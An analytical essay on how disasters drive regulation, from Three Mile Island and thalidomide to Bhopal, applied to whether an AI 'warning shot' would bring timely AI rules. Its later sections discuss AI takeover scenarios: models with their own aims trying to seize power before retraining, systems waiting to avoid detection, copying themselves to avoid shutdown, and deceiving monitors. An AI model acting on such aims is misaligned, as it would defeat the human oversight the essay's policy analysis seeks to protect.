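Seven years before Chernobyl, a much smaller accident changed American nuclear regulation at least as much as Chernobyl did. On 28 March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania and let cooling water escape. The instruments misled the operators, who cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted. The containment building, which Chernobyl lacked, kept in almost all the radioactive material. Nobody died in the accident, but well over 100,000 frightened people temporarily left the area.

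Seven months later, a presidential commission demanded fundamental changes in how both the industry and the regulator worked. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission paused new operating licences for about a year. It then brought in stricter rules on training, control rooms and evacuation plans, and put resident inspectors in every plant. The industry set up its own inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, in 1979. The world association founded in 1989 followed its example.

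Several things made this easier than writing rules from nothing. The regulator already had the legal power to impose most of the changes, so Congress did not have to pass a licensing law. The companies also had a reason of their own to cooperate, because an accident at the worst-run plant could turn the public against all of them. The accident also received extremely heavy news coverage, and *The China Syndrome*, a film about a cover-up at a nuclear plant, had opened in cinemas twelve days before it.

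An earlier near miss had changed much less. In September 1977 a valve of the same type stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators also cut back the emergency cooling, but they found the fault in time. An engineer at the company that built both reactors warned colleagues that the operators' mistake could be disastrous at higher power. The warning did not reach the operators at Three Mile Island, and people acted on the problem only after the accident there wrecked a reactor and alarmed the country.

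### Whether the retreat from nuclear power cost lives

Some countries went beyond new safety rules and turned away from nuclear power. Italians voted against it in three referendums in November 1987, and Italy had closed its last reactors by 1990. The Philippines never switched on a reactor it had almost finished, and Poland abandoned one under construction. Germany agreed on a phase-out in 2000, extended its reactors' lives in 2010, reversed the extension after Fukushima and closed its last three reactors in April 2023.

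Other countries kept using nuclear power. Ukraine, where the accident happened, still gets more than half its electricity from it. The Wilson Center, an American research institute, observed that countries closer to Chernobyl seem less affected by the memory of the accident. Public fear alone did not determine policy. In Finland, the share of people with a positive view of nuclear energy fell from 35 to 22 per cent after the accident, according to Makarin and colleagues, but the country later built another reactor.

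Supporters of nuclear power argue that the retreat from it killed far more people than the accident, because countries burned coal and gas instead. In *What if Chernobyl had been a coal-burning power plant?*, Pineda, Núñez-Mujica and colleagues (2026) compared the disaster with an imaginary Soviet coal plant that produced the same electricity between 1977 and 2023. They concluded that the coal plant's smoke would have caused many more early deaths. The paper comes from the Anthropocene Institute, which promotes nuclear energy, but this conclusion is plausible because fine particles from coal kill people even when a plant is running normally. They also claim that the coal plant would have released more radioactive material, which can be true only by weight, because the accident released vastly more radioactivity.

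Makarin and colleagues estimated the effect worldwide. They found that the average country added 0.3 fewer reactors a year after Chernobyl than before, and multiplied this by 34 countries and 38 years to get 389 missing reactors. From satellite measurements of air pollution near nuclear plants, they estimated that each new plant saves about 816,000 years of life. By these estimates, the missing reactors would have saved about 318 million years of life.

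They warn readers not to take the total literally, and it looks much too high. The world has only about 440 working reactors, so the calculation assumes that it would have almost twice as many without Chernobyl. It also multiplies the number of missing reactors by the benefit of a whole plant, although many plants have several reactors. A bigger problem is that reactors usually take most of a decade to plan and build, so the drop in openings just after 1986 must largely reflect decisions from the 1970s. American utilities stopped ordering reactors in 1978, before either accident, because costs were rising and demand for electricity had slowed. Scientific American's *Chernobyl Didn't Kill Nuclear Power* calls the accident just one factor.

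Even so, the argument holds if the estimate is a hundred times too high. The loss would still be about 3 million life-years, compared with 900,000 from 60,000 cancer deaths at 15 years of life lost in each. The environmentalist Porritt, in *CHERNOBYL + 40*, replies that solar power is now cheaper than nuclear and much quicker to build. He has a good case about what to build today, but in 1990 solar power was far too expensive to replace a reactor, and the realistic alternative was usually coal or gas.

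The slowdown may also have made nuclear power less safe than it could have been. Makarin and colleagues found that the average age of reactors in democracies rose by almost four years relative to those elsewhere, as utilities kept old plants running instead of replacing them. The researchers put the risk of core damage in older designs at about one in 100,000 per reactor each year, a hundred times the limit that Russell described to Whitworth as acceptable for a meltdown. The newest designs come much closer to his limit, and some meet it.

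The same study suggests that fossil fuel companies and mining unions made use of the public's fear. In the 1986 election cycle, American fossil fuel companies increased their political donations by about 40 per cent relative to other companies, though the estimate is only weakly significant. After Chernobyl, but not before, members of Congress who received more of this money were more likely to vote against nuclear power. In Britain, members of parliament sponsored by mining unions began giving more anti-nuclear speeches, but not more speeches about health or clean air. Coal miners had lost a year-long strike in 1985 against a government that favoured nuclear power, so they already had reasons to oppose nuclear power before the accident gave them a better argument.

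### How a disaster becomes a law

The political scientist John Kingdon's theory of why governments suddenly take up some issues and ignore others fits this pattern. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), he drew on 247 interviews about health and transport policy in Washington to describe three "streams" that run mostly independently of one another.

The problem stream consists of conditions that people think the government should address. Statistics or a disaster can draw attention to a problem. The policy stream consists of proposals that officials, academics and campaigners have been working on, often for years and sometimes with no particular problem in mind. The politics stream includes the public mood, elections and the strength of organised interests. Major change becomes likely when somebody can join the three streams, a moment Kingdon called a policy window. Windows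 close quickly as attention moves on, so people who begin drafting a proposal after the disaster are often too late.

Thomas Birkland looked more closely at the disasters themselves, which he and others call focusing events. By his definition, a focusing event is sudden and fairly rare. It causes harm, or shows that greater harm is possible, and the harm falls on a particular place or group. The public and policymakers learn of it at almost the same time, so officials can't play it down before anyone else has heard. A slow rise in deaths from air pollution doesn't qualify, however large, which helps to explain why Chernobyl frightened people more than coal did.

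In *After Disaster*, Birkland compared US earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. He measured attention through news coverage and testimony to Congress, and examined who testified and what they asked for. Events usually increased attention, but what happened next depended on who was organised to use it. A community of scientists and engineers pressed for stronger buildings after each earthquake. There was no comparable group for hurricanes at the time, so Congress mostly talked about relief money.

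The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill in Alaska in March 1989 is his clearest example of a disaster that broke a deadlock. Congress had argued since the 1970s over who should pay for oil spills, and it passed the Oil Pollution Act in August 1990. The debate over nuclear power was more polarised. Opponents and supporters each interpreted Three Mile Island in their own way, and the most important reforms came from the regulator and the industry, not Congress.

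The theory would be circular if an event were called "focusing" only after it had changed something. Birkland avoids this by calling disasters potential focusing events and by also studying ones that led to nothing. He and Kathryn Schwaeble later wrote in *Agenda Setting and the Policy Process* that such events work differently at different times and in different policy areas. The theory is therefore better at explaining why a law passed than at predicting whether the next disaster will lead to one.

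### Two drug disasters and Bhopal

The best precedent for what the company head hoped for comes from American medicine. In the autumn of 1937, the Massengill company of Tennessee sold sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug, dissolved in a poisonous chemical related to antifreeze. The company had not tested the mixture for safety, and no law required it to. More than 100 people died, many of them children. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could seize the remaining bottles only because the company had called the product an "elixir", which by definition contains alcohol, and this one had none.

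A bill to replace the old drug law had been stuck in Congress since 1933. Congress now added a requirement that companies show the FDA evidence of a new drug's safety before selling it, and President Roosevelt signed the law in June 1938. In this case a disaster helped create a licensing system within nine months, after a death toll far below most projections for Chernobyl. The system was mild at first, because a company could start selling its drug if the FDA raised no objection within 60 days.

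Thalidomide led to a stricter drug law. Doctors in many countries prescribed this sedative to pregnant women from the late 1950s, and about 10,000 babies were born with severe defects, often without fully formed arms or legs. The United States largely escaped because Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the FDA, held up the manufacturer's application and repeatedly asked for better evidence. By the time *The Washington Post* told her story in July 1962, opponents had weakened a drug bill sponsored by Senator Estes Kefauver. Congress then strengthened the bill and passed it with no votes against, and President Kennedy signed it that October.

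The American law was thus a response to other countries' disaster and a near miss at home. Its most important new rule required companies to prove that their drugs worked, although the problem with thalidomide was that it was unsafe. Kefauver had started by investigating high drug prices, and he wanted to stop companies charging for useless products. The rule proved very valuable because it made careful clinical trials standard. West Germany, where thalidomide was invented and did the most harm, did not pass a comparably strict law until 1976.

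Bhopal was far deadlier. On the night of 2 December 1984, a pesticide plant run by an Indian subsidiary of the American company Union Carbide leaked about 40 tonnes of toxic gas over the city. The gas killed at least 2,000 people within days, and estimates of the eventual toll run to 15,000 or more. India passed the Environment (Protection) Act in May 1986, which gave the central government wide powers to set standards and close dangerous plants. In practice the law was much weaker, because enforcement depended heavily on state pollution boards that often lacked staff and money.

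Bhopal had more effect in the United States after a leak at a Union Carbide plant in West Virginia in August 1985 sent more than 100 people to hospital. Nobody died, but the leak showed Americans that a similar accident could happen at home. In October 1986 Congress required companies to tell the public which dangerous chemicals they stored and released, and required local authorities to plan for accidents. Several states and cities already had "right-to-know" laws that campaigners and unions had fought for. The federal law relied on publicity and did not require a licence to run a chemical plant, which made it much easier to get through Congress.

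### Disasters that changed little

An earlier Soviet nuclear disaster brought no treaty and no public inquiry. On 29 September 1957 a tank of radioactive waste exploded at the Mayak plutonium works in the Urals, and most of the world did not hear about it for years. The authorities eventually moved about 10,000 people without telling them the real reason, and did not publicly admit the accident until 1989. Chernobyl might also have stayed secret and brought no treaty or inquiry if the wind had not carried its fallout to Sweden, although an open reactor fire would have been much harder to hide.

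Publicity is not enough either. In December 2012 a gunman killed 20 children and six adults at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut. The shooting was national news within hours, and polls showed that around nine in ten Americans supported wider background checks for gun buyers. In April 2013 a Senate proposal to widen them won 54 votes to 46, six short of the number needed to overcome a filibuster. Several states tightened their laws, but Congress passed no significant gun law until 2022, after another school massacre in Uvalde, Texas. In Kingdon's terms, there was a clear problem and a proposal, but the politics did not change enough.

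| Event | Deaths | What already existed | What followed, and how soon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mayak, 1957 | Unknown | No public debate | Nothing public for decades |
| Sulfanilamide, 1937 | Over 100 | A stalled drug bill | Proof of safety before sale, 9 months |
| Thalidomide, 1962 | Few in the US | A weakened drug bill | Proof that drugs work, 3 months after the news broke |
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | None | A regulator with licensing powers | New rules and an industry inspectorate, within about a year |
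| Bhopal, 1984 | Thousands | In the US, state and city right-to-know laws | Indian law in 17 months, US law in 22 |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | About 30 at once, thousands projected | National licensing and IAEA guidelines | Two conventions in 5 months, a weak safety treaty in 8 years |
| Sandy Hook, 2012 | 26 | A background-check bill | No major federal law for over 9 years |

The number of deaths explains very little of this. Three Mile Island killed nobody but quickly led to reform. Bhopal killed thousands, yet the laws that followed came more slowly, and those in the United States did not include licensing. It mattered more whether the public found out quickly and could tell what had caused the harm, and whether somebody had a proposal ready. The strength of the opposition mattered just as much. Massengill was one disgraced company, and after thalidomide few politicians wanted to be seen defending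 drug makers, but the gun lobby kept its supporters in the Senate.

The kind of rule also mattered. Governments agreed within months to report accidents to each other, but took eight years to agree on a safety treaty, which had no penalties. An international rule needs the consent of the countries it restricts, whereas Congress could regulate American drug makers without their consent.

These seven famous cases can't show how often disasters lead to regulation. People remember the sulfanilamide deaths partly because a law followed, and have forgotten many industrial accidents that changed nothing, so any list like this one makes reform look more common than it is. The cases are better evidence about speed. When governments acted within a year, they were nearly always finishing or strengthening something they already had, and that starting point heavily influenced what the new rules contained.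 For example, Kefauver's bill, which still shapes how the United States tests medicines, came out of an inquiry into drug prices.

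## Whether an AI disaster would bring the right rules in time

The United States began requiring proof that medicines were both safe and effective only after two disasters, almost 25 years apart. The company head and Russell both think that a later AI failure could end human control, in which case governments might be able to learn only from the first large disaster.

### The argument for a useful warning

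*Preparing for a warning shot*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that a warning before an AI disaster now looks more likely than it once did. For years, many people who worried about AI expected none, because they thought a dangerous system would seem harmless until it was strong enough to win. But companies retrain and replace their models often, so a model with aims of its own can't count on keeping them and might clumsily try to seize power while it still can. Models are also excellent at some tasks and poor at others, so one could more easily overrate its chances and fail in public. If progress is slow or uneven, something has more time to go wrong on a small scale first.

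A public failure would also make regulation easier to defend. Politicians struggle to justify costly rules against a danger that has only been forecast, and the essay suggests that pauses or compulsory oversight may become realistic only after an incident. Amodei reasoned similarly before his September call for a slowdown, when he said that much more significant action would depend on "stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger than we have today".

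For a disaster to bring the right rules in time, it has to happen while people can still correct or stop AI systems, and it has to leave governments able to act. People must also see AI as its cause. The rules that follow must reduce the danger of losing control of AI, which may be quite different from what caused the disaster.

### What a disaster would have to change

Some invented numbers show what the company head's "best case" depends on. Suppose an AI catastrophe that kills everybody is 20 per cent likely without good rules and 2 per cent likely with them. Suppose also that good rules are 50 per cent likely if there is a Chernobyl-scale disaster and 10 per cent likely if there isn't.

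After the disaster, the risk of the later catastrophe is 0.5 × 2% + 0.5 × 20%, or 11 per cent. Without the disaster, it is 0.1 × 2% + 0.9 × 20%, or 18.2 per cent. The table adds two cases in which the disaster raises the chance of getting the right rules in time by less.

| Invented case | Chance of good rules with a disaster | Chance without | Later risk with a disaster | Later risk without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
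| The disaster helps | 50% | 10% | 11% | 18.2% |
| It makes no difference | 20% | 20% | 16.4% | 16.4% |
| It makes agreement harder | 5% | 10% | 19.1% | 18.2% |

The benefit comes entirely from the difference between the second and third columns. The later risk falls by 1.8 percentage points for every ten points the disaster adds to the chance of good rules. If the disaster doesn't raise that chance, the deaths it causes bring no reduction in later risk.

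The calculation should also count those victims. With eight billion people alive, a fall of 7.2 points in the risk of extinction would prevent about 576 million expected deaths, far more than the millions at the top of Russell's range. A disaster that killed a million people would save more lives than it took, in expectation, if it raised the chance of good rules by just 0.07 percentage points. Nobody can estimate political probabilities that finely. By this arithmetic, almost any disaster seems worthwhile if one assumes that it helps a little, which is a good reason to distrust the arithmetic.

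It also leaves out ways a disaster could make things worse. Some disasters might turn into the catastrophe itself, for instance because the AI responsible is already out of control. If more than about 8 per cent of disasters did so, the advantage in the first row would disappear. It would also disappear if governments that failed to write good rules reacted by racing harder, raising the later risk from 20 per cent to more than about 34 per cent.

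Even in the first row, the best case is that governments write good rules without a disaster, which leaves a 2 per cent risk and no victims. The company head can leave this case out only if he thinks it has close to zero chance of happening, and the 10 per cent chance in the example is already pessimistic.

### Whether the warning would come in time

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book calling for a halt to frontier AI, argues that a system capable of taking over would probably not give people a chance to stop it. "Superintelligences don't give warning shots," according to the book's online supplement, *Will there be warning shots?* A system clever enough to win would see the advantage of waiting until it could. Any disaster that people survive would therefore almost certainly come from a much weaker AI.

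The best reply is that models are retrained often, so a model that waits may lose its aims before it gets a chance to act on them. But *Preparing for a warning shot* concedes that a model confident of passing its aims on to its successors might prefer to do that quietly.

The reply is stronger for disasters that people cause with AI. A terrorist or hacker doesn't need superintelligence and can act as soon as a model is useful enough. Russell's engineered pandemic is one example, and an AI-assisted attack on a power grid would be another. These disasters are the most likely to come early, but they are the least informative about whether people can control a machine with its own aims.

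People may also demand evidence that could only come too late. *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, defines a convincing warning shot as an event after which more than half of policymakers want to stop AI development. When its author asked a researcher what would change his mind, the researcher said an AI would have to take control of a data centre. The author thought it would probably be too late by then.

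Surviving a disaster doesn't guarantee enough time to write the right rules either. *Warning shots for AI existential risk*, a 2026 analysis that also favours an immediate halt, points out that a severe pandemic could keep governments busy for years while AI development continued at nearly the same speed. A disaster near the top of Russell's range might therefore be a worse warning than one near the bottom. Officials would take it more seriously but have much less time for anything except the emergency.

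### Whether people would blame AI

Holly Elmore, who founded the campaign group PauseAI US, describes a hypothetical disaster in *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*. An AI system that runs intensive-care equipment kills several thousand patients because it calculates that this would reduce costs and suffering. The cause is unclear at first. One hospital blames a power cut and another a faulty update, lawyers look for explanations that protect their clients, and a relative suspects murder. By the time investigators find the cause, much of the public has moved on, and some people don't believe them.

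Her story assumes that nearly everything goes wrong, and a real investigation might be faster. But the difficulty is serious for an engineered pandemic, the disaster people most often have in mind. Scientists still disagree about where COVID-19 came from. To blame AI for a pandemic, they would have to show that somebody designed the virus and that an AI system gave them important help. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* suggests that the AI company's records might reveal this, but the company may not have kept them, may not want to hand them over, or may be unable to connect scattered questions from several accounts. A careful terrorist could also avoid leaving such records by running a model on his own computer.

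Cyberattacks are easier to trace. In 2025 Anthropic discovered and partly disrupted an attack carried out mostly by its Claude model. After a breach of Mexican government agencies, investigators could tell from the speed of the code changes that AI was involved. Even then, people might not blame AI. If a hostile country used AI to cut off electricity during a crisis, most of the public would blame that country.

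The same analysis notes that public opinion matters more here than the truth. People could react strongly against AI after a disaster it had little to do with. That reaction would help to meet the condition but make good rules less likely, because legislators would be trying to prevent something that hadn't happened. The essay *Warning shots* adds that political groups now get their news from such different sources that they may not agree on what happened.

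### Smoke without an alarm

Even when a danger is fairly obvious, people may wait for others to react first. Eliezer Yudkowsky explains this in *There's no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence* (2017) with an experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley. They asked groups of three students to fill in a questionnaire while smoke entered the room. In five of the eight groups nobody reported the smoke, even when it made them cough. Students reacted 75 per cent of the time when they were alone, but only 10 per cent of the time when they sat with two actors who pretended not to care.

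Yudkowsky concludes that people stay in their seats mainly because they fear looking foolish. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke is, since most alarms are false, but everyone knows that everyone else has heard it too, so nobody is embarrassed to leave. He predicted that AI would never produce an equivalent, because experts could always dismiss a new achievement by saying that the task had turned out to be easier than it looked.

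He was writing about signs that AGI was near, and a disaster would be much harder to explain away than a computer's victory at Go. Katja Grace (2021), who studies the future of AI at the research group AI Impacts, agreed with about half of his essay but questioned whether people need an alarm. She thought people usually escape dangers, including fires, through a gradual build-up of evidence and discussion.

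The events of 2026 fit her account better than his. Hundreds of AI company employees and several company heads have publicly asked for ways to slow down, and Altman can predict superintelligence within a couple of years without seeming eccentric. No single event made such statements respectable. But Yudkowsky was right that the evidence would stay open to dispute, and people who agree that very capable AI is close still disagree about what governments should do.

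### Whether the rules would fit the larger danger

Nate Soares, in *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much*, treats the COVID-19 pandemic as a trial run. In early 2021 he advised people to do everything they could to get governments to take biological risks seriously. If they couldn't get a ban on gain-of-function research, which can make viruses deadlier or more infectious, he saw no hope of stopping AI. By 2022, he wrote, campaigners had achieved "approximately nothing", even though the pandemic had killed tens of millions of people and only a few researchers wanted the research to continue. Whole industries, by contrast, want AI development to continue.

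Soares has a strong point about the balance of interests, because governments that couldn't overcome a handful of virologists would find it far harder to overcome the world's richest companies. But COVID-19 is a poor test of how governments respond to a clear warning, because nobody has established that it came from a laboratory and its connection to this kind of research was disputed from the start. An AI disaster with an obvious cause would be easier to act on. American policy has also moved since Soares wrote. *Will there be warning shots?* acknowledges that by 2025 the United States seemed inclined to stop funding such research, although countries had done little to coordinate. For AI, a national response that took five years might come too late to help.

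Daniel Kokotajlo, who later founded the AI Futures Project, said the only good counterargument he had heard was that governments are large and strange enough to succeed at a hard task after failing at an easier one. He suggested this might leave a 10 per cent hope of a sane response to AI. Another reader listed things governments had done well, including the Nunn-Lugar programme, through which the United States helped to secure and dismantle former Soviet weapons, and the preparations for the Y2K computer bug. These examples show that governments can act on a technical danger, and in the case of Y2K they did so without a disaster first. A defender of Soares replied that stopping dangerous AI is harder than any of these tasks, so governments would have to do better than they ever have.

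A British reader had found it easy to influence policy during the pandemic. But in the United States, Congress dropped $30 billion for pandemic preparation from a spending bill, and a reader who had followed this thought too few voters had asked for the money. Both accounts suggest that the outcome depended partly on the amount of campaigning.

The more specific worry is that governments would act quickly but in the wrong direction. If a terrorist used AI to cause a pandemic, companies could say that the real danger was the wrong people using it, and that the world urgently needed better AI to defend itself. Anthropic has already made a similar argument about cyberattacks, saying that the abilities that make its model useful to attackers also make it crucial for defence. Defenders do need good tools, but this argument is also a reason to build more capable models, which makes the control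 problem harder. Military disasters might have the same effect, because a country that saw what an enemy's AI could do would probably want its own.

A disaster could also help bring the right rules even if those rules don't address its cause. *Will there be warning shots?* compares this to the American invasion of Iraq after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Iraq had little to do with the attacks, but officials who already wanted to overthrow its government used them as a reason to invade. Politicians who were ready to restrict superintelligence could do the same after an accident with a much simpler system. The precedent is uncomfortable for supporters of good regulation, because people with bad plans could also use a disaster this way.

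Even good rules might not fix the problem. After a fire killed the three Apollo 1 astronauts in 1967, NASA's engineers could investigate the wiring, the pure-oxygen atmosphere and the materials in the cabin, and redesign the spacecraft. AI companies can't trace most bad behaviour to a specific part of the model, so they retrain the model until the behaviour becomes rare. A disaster might persuade governments to demand a repair that nobody knows how to make, though they could still order companies to stop until somebody found out how.

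### What forecasters think

Surveys on this question are scarce, but two studies by the Forecasting Research Institute are relevant. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports the views of 22 people who disagreed strongly about the risk. The concerned group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 per cent, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12 per cent. The concerned group would have lowered its estimate after a series of escalating disasters, presumably because its members expected people to respond. This modestly supports the company head's view, but it comes from the people most likely to share his fears.

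According to *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction*, the most important disagreement was over whether testers would find an AI that could copy itself and avoid being shut down. Even if they did, the sceptics would raise their estimate only from 0.1 to 1 per cent. Governments advised by such sceptics would probably tighten some rules but not intervene in the AI race.

In the later study, *Conditional trees* (2024), the institute rated questions by how much forecasters would learn about AI risk from the answers. The most informative question was whether AI would cause large-scale deaths and governments would respond ineffectually. It scored 6.34 per cent of the theoretical maximum, against 0.13 per cent for a question about restrictions on computing power. The top-rated question combines the disaster and the response, so its score can't show which mattered more.

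### Hinton's forecast for 2026 or 2027

In November 2026 Geoffrey Hinton told the Guardian, "Either later this year or next year we'll see Chernobyl," and added that it might be enough to make people pay attention. According to Landymore's *AI Godfather Says to Get Ready for a Chernobyl-Style "Blackout"* (2026), he meant an attack on energy systems that causes widespread power failures or brings down world finance for some time. Ifeng's *AI教父辛顿：今明年AI领域有可能发生切尔诺贝利等级的事故* (2026) reports that he compared an OpenAI system's intrusion into Hugging Face that summer to Three Mile Island, a dangerous warning but not yet the real disaster.

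The reports differ about who would be responsible for the disaster. Ifeng describes hackers using AI and rules out a machine rebellion, while Landymore says the systems might act alone or for somebody else. An attack by hackers would naturally lead to rules on security and access, but governments might learn little from it about machines that resist control.

Unlike the company head in Russell's story, Hinton speaks under his own name, gives a date by which his prediction can be proved wrong, and doesn't call the disaster the best available outcome. He came closer to the company head's view a year earlier, when NDTV's *Musk Will Get Richer, Many Will Lose Jobs* (2025) reported him as saying that humanity might need a "Chernobyl moment" to understand the danger.

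The disaster Hinton describes may be much smaller than Russell's. He gives no number of deaths and says "we could recover from it". A week without banks or electricity would be very costly and would kill some people, but it need not kill thousands. It would certainly attract attention. When criminals attacked the American fuel company Colonial Pipeline in 2021, they compromised its billing systems, not the pipeline's controls, yet motorists queued for petrol and the White House got involved. In 2015, a more sophisticated attack cut off power to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours, but few people outside computer security remember it. An outage as long as the one Hinton describes would affect ordinary life far more than either attack did.

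The weakest part of Russell's forecast is his expectation that the disaster would make world leaders take notice. He excludes President Trump, which is a very large exception because the companies building the most capable systems are mostly American. Other governments could require tests before letting those companies sell to their citizens, but they couldn't easily stop them from developing a dangerous system in the United States.

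Hinton wants compulsory safety tests, independent evaluation and common international standards. Like Russell, he believes there is a larger danger beyond the disaster. He told Siobhan Kennedy in *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming* (2026) that there was a "significant chance" of AI exterminating humanity. He favours slowing development now, so he is not recommending that anyone wait for the disaster he forecasts.

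### If the larger danger is a story

The warning-shot argument assumes that something worse is coming. The science writer Philip Ball and other sceptics regard talk of extinction as a flattering story that the AI industry tells about its products. In their view, a company head who calls mass death the best case is telling the most extreme version of that story, and such talk makes the harm AI does today look trivial. That harm includes chatbots encouraging children to kill themselves, which Russell said had happened.

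The story does suit some companies, but they didn't invent it. Turing's warning dates from 1951, when there was no AI industry, and several of the people who now repeat it have nothing to sell. The sceptics' more important point is that if extinction is a fantasy, governments that prepare for it will waste effort they could have spent on fraud, unsafe products or the concentration of power in a few companies.

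A sceptic would replace the 20 per cent risk in the invented example with a much smaller one, such as the 0.12 per cent from the Forecasting Research Institute's sceptical group. If good rules would again cut the risk to a tenth, a disaster that raised the chance of good rules from 10 to 50 per cent would prevent about 3.5 million expected deaths. That is more than the disaster would cause if it killed thousands, but less if it killed four million. Someone who puts the risk at zero would expect the disaster to prevent no deaths.

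Sceptics could nonetheless be more optimistic than Russell about what happens after a disaster. They want rules against harms that people can already see, and a disaster makes those rules easier to pass. The hardest of the four conditions, that the new rules address a danger much larger than the disaster, matters only to people who believe in that danger.

### Calling mass death a best case

"I will never hope for a disaster," Elmore writes. She thinks it is callous for people trying to prevent harm to look forward to the harm that would prove them right, and that doing so distracts them from their work. One reader suggested hoping for "windows of opportunity" instead. That is better, because an election or a frightening demonstration can also create one, but the phrase is only a euphemism if the person using it still expects the window to come from thousands of deaths.

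The company head may have been making a prediction rather than hoping for a disaster. A doctor who says that losing a leg is the best outcome a patient can expect is not wishing for an amputation. Whitworth's account, in which he worries about such an event, supports this reading. If so, the remark should be judged on whether it's accurate.

But a doctor didn't cause the injury, whereas the company head is still building products that might cause the disaster. He can choose to slow down even if he would lose his job, but the people who would die have no such choice. Many of them would live in countries that have no influence over AI companies and may have gained little from AI.

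The arithmetic can also lead people to act badly. If a disaster that kills a million people is worth having because it slightly raises the chance of good rules, then preventing one looks like a mistake. Somebody who believed this could leave a known fault unfixed or keep quiet about an imminent attack. There is no evidence that the company head or Russell reasons this way. Still, an argument that gives people who build safeguards a reason to let them fail needs much better support than invented probabilities. Rules against sacrificing people without their consent exist partly because people who make these calculations tend to be too confident in them.

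### When waiting becomes an excuse

Expecting rules to come only after a disaster can also make a disaster more likely to be needed. If campaigners think governments won't act before then, they may stop asking for rules now, and officials can tell themselves that the time hasn't come. *Will there be warning shots?* warns against treating each alarm as a reason to wait for a clearer one. The company head's despair of governments carries some of this risk.

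*Preparing for a warning shot* recommends deciding how to respond to a disaster in advance, rather than waiting until panic and commercial pressure take over. A government could commit now to suspending a type of AI work if a particular failure occurred. A reader of Elmore's essay proposed keeping policies ready and building relationships with officials who might need them. This approach partly conflicts with campaigning now, because the same reader thought that people might lose influence by making some arguments today that would sound sensible later.

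Elmore thinks the groundwork is the same either way, and cites her own experience. When she first saw ChatGPT hold a conversation, she already had firm ideas about what such a machine would mean, so she left her job in another field and founded PauseAI US within months. Millions of others saw the same chatbot and were merely impressed. She infers that an event works as a warning only for people who already understand what it would show and what they should do next.

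The invented numbers support her case more than waiting. Campaigning that raises the chance of good rules without a disaster from 10 to 20 per cent lowers the later risk from 18.2 to 16.4 per cent, and this benefit doesn't depend on anyone dying. Work that raises the chance of good rules after a disaster from 50 to 60 per cent lowers the risk by the same 1.8 points, but only if the disaster happens. A well-drafted law and officials who understand it would be useful with or without a disaster.

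## What governments did about AI in 2026 without a disaster on that scale

Several governments had already passed AI laws when Russell spoke in Delhi, and no disaster had prompted them, so the claim he repeated, that only a disaster can bring regulation, was false if taken literally. The company head who made the claim presumably knew about these laws and meant something stronger. In the version Gardels quotes, Russell's phrase is "effective intervention", which suggests rules that could stop or at least slow the AI race. The ten months after Delhi are a better test of that stronger claim, because governments faced several near misses but no catastrophe.

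### Laws written before any disaster

The European Union's AI Act goes furthest. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, and it came into force in August 2024. Since August 2025, companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU have had to document them and cooperate with regulators, according to SecureWorld's *Trump AI Executive Order Gives NSA Classified Role Over Frontier Models*. Makers of the most powerful models, roughly those that took more than 10^25 calculations to train, must also test for serious risks, reduce them and report serious incidents. Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, which lists loss of control among the four main risks to examine. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine companies that break these rules up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover, and it can require them to withdraw a model.

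An amendment to the EU's AI Act known as the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the duties on high-risk AI, such as systems that help decide who gets a job or a loan. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The first of these duties would otherwise have begun within a week of the amendment taking effect. The delay doesn't affect the duties on the most powerful models, and those duties matter more for the control problem.

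California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires large developers of frontier models to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger. The law defines a catastrophe as a single event that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage, a far lower threshold than the thousands of deaths at the bottom of Russell's range. The causes it lists include a model evading its developer's control. In some circumstances, a company must also report a model that deceives it to get around monitoring. But the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is very little for a company like Anthropic, valued at roughly $1 trillion before it sold shares to the public.

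New York's RAISE Act will take effect on 1 January 2027. It requires similar plans and gives companies 72 hours to report an incident. Legislators first passed a stricter version, which barred companies from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated that clause out of the final law.

The clause would have brought New York closer to the licensing Russell wants. Without it, all three laws mainly require companies to describe dangers and report failures, and only the EU has much power to remove a model from the market. The state laws may not last. The law firm Pillsbury reports that in June, members of both parties in Congress published a draft that would temporarily override some state AI laws. The three laws disprove the literal claim, but the AI race continues largely unaffected by them.

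### How Claude Mythos changed American policy

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company gave it only to selected organisations, which used it to repair their own systems. Nobody had been hurt, but the announcement helped to reverse the policy of the US administration, which had spent its first year removing rules on AI. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, also attributes the change to evidence of models getting around their guardrails and to a quarrel between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which had refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons.

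In its first attempt at a new policy, the White House invited company heads to watch President Trump sign an executive order on 21 May, but it dropped the order after some last-minute calls. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) pointed out in *AI Governance by Phone Call* that the order had not even claimed the power to compel anyone. Trump signed a very similar text on 2 June. According to the policy analyst Dean Ball, quoted in *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing Prior To Frontier*, the one major difference was that the government would have 30 days to review a model instead of 90.

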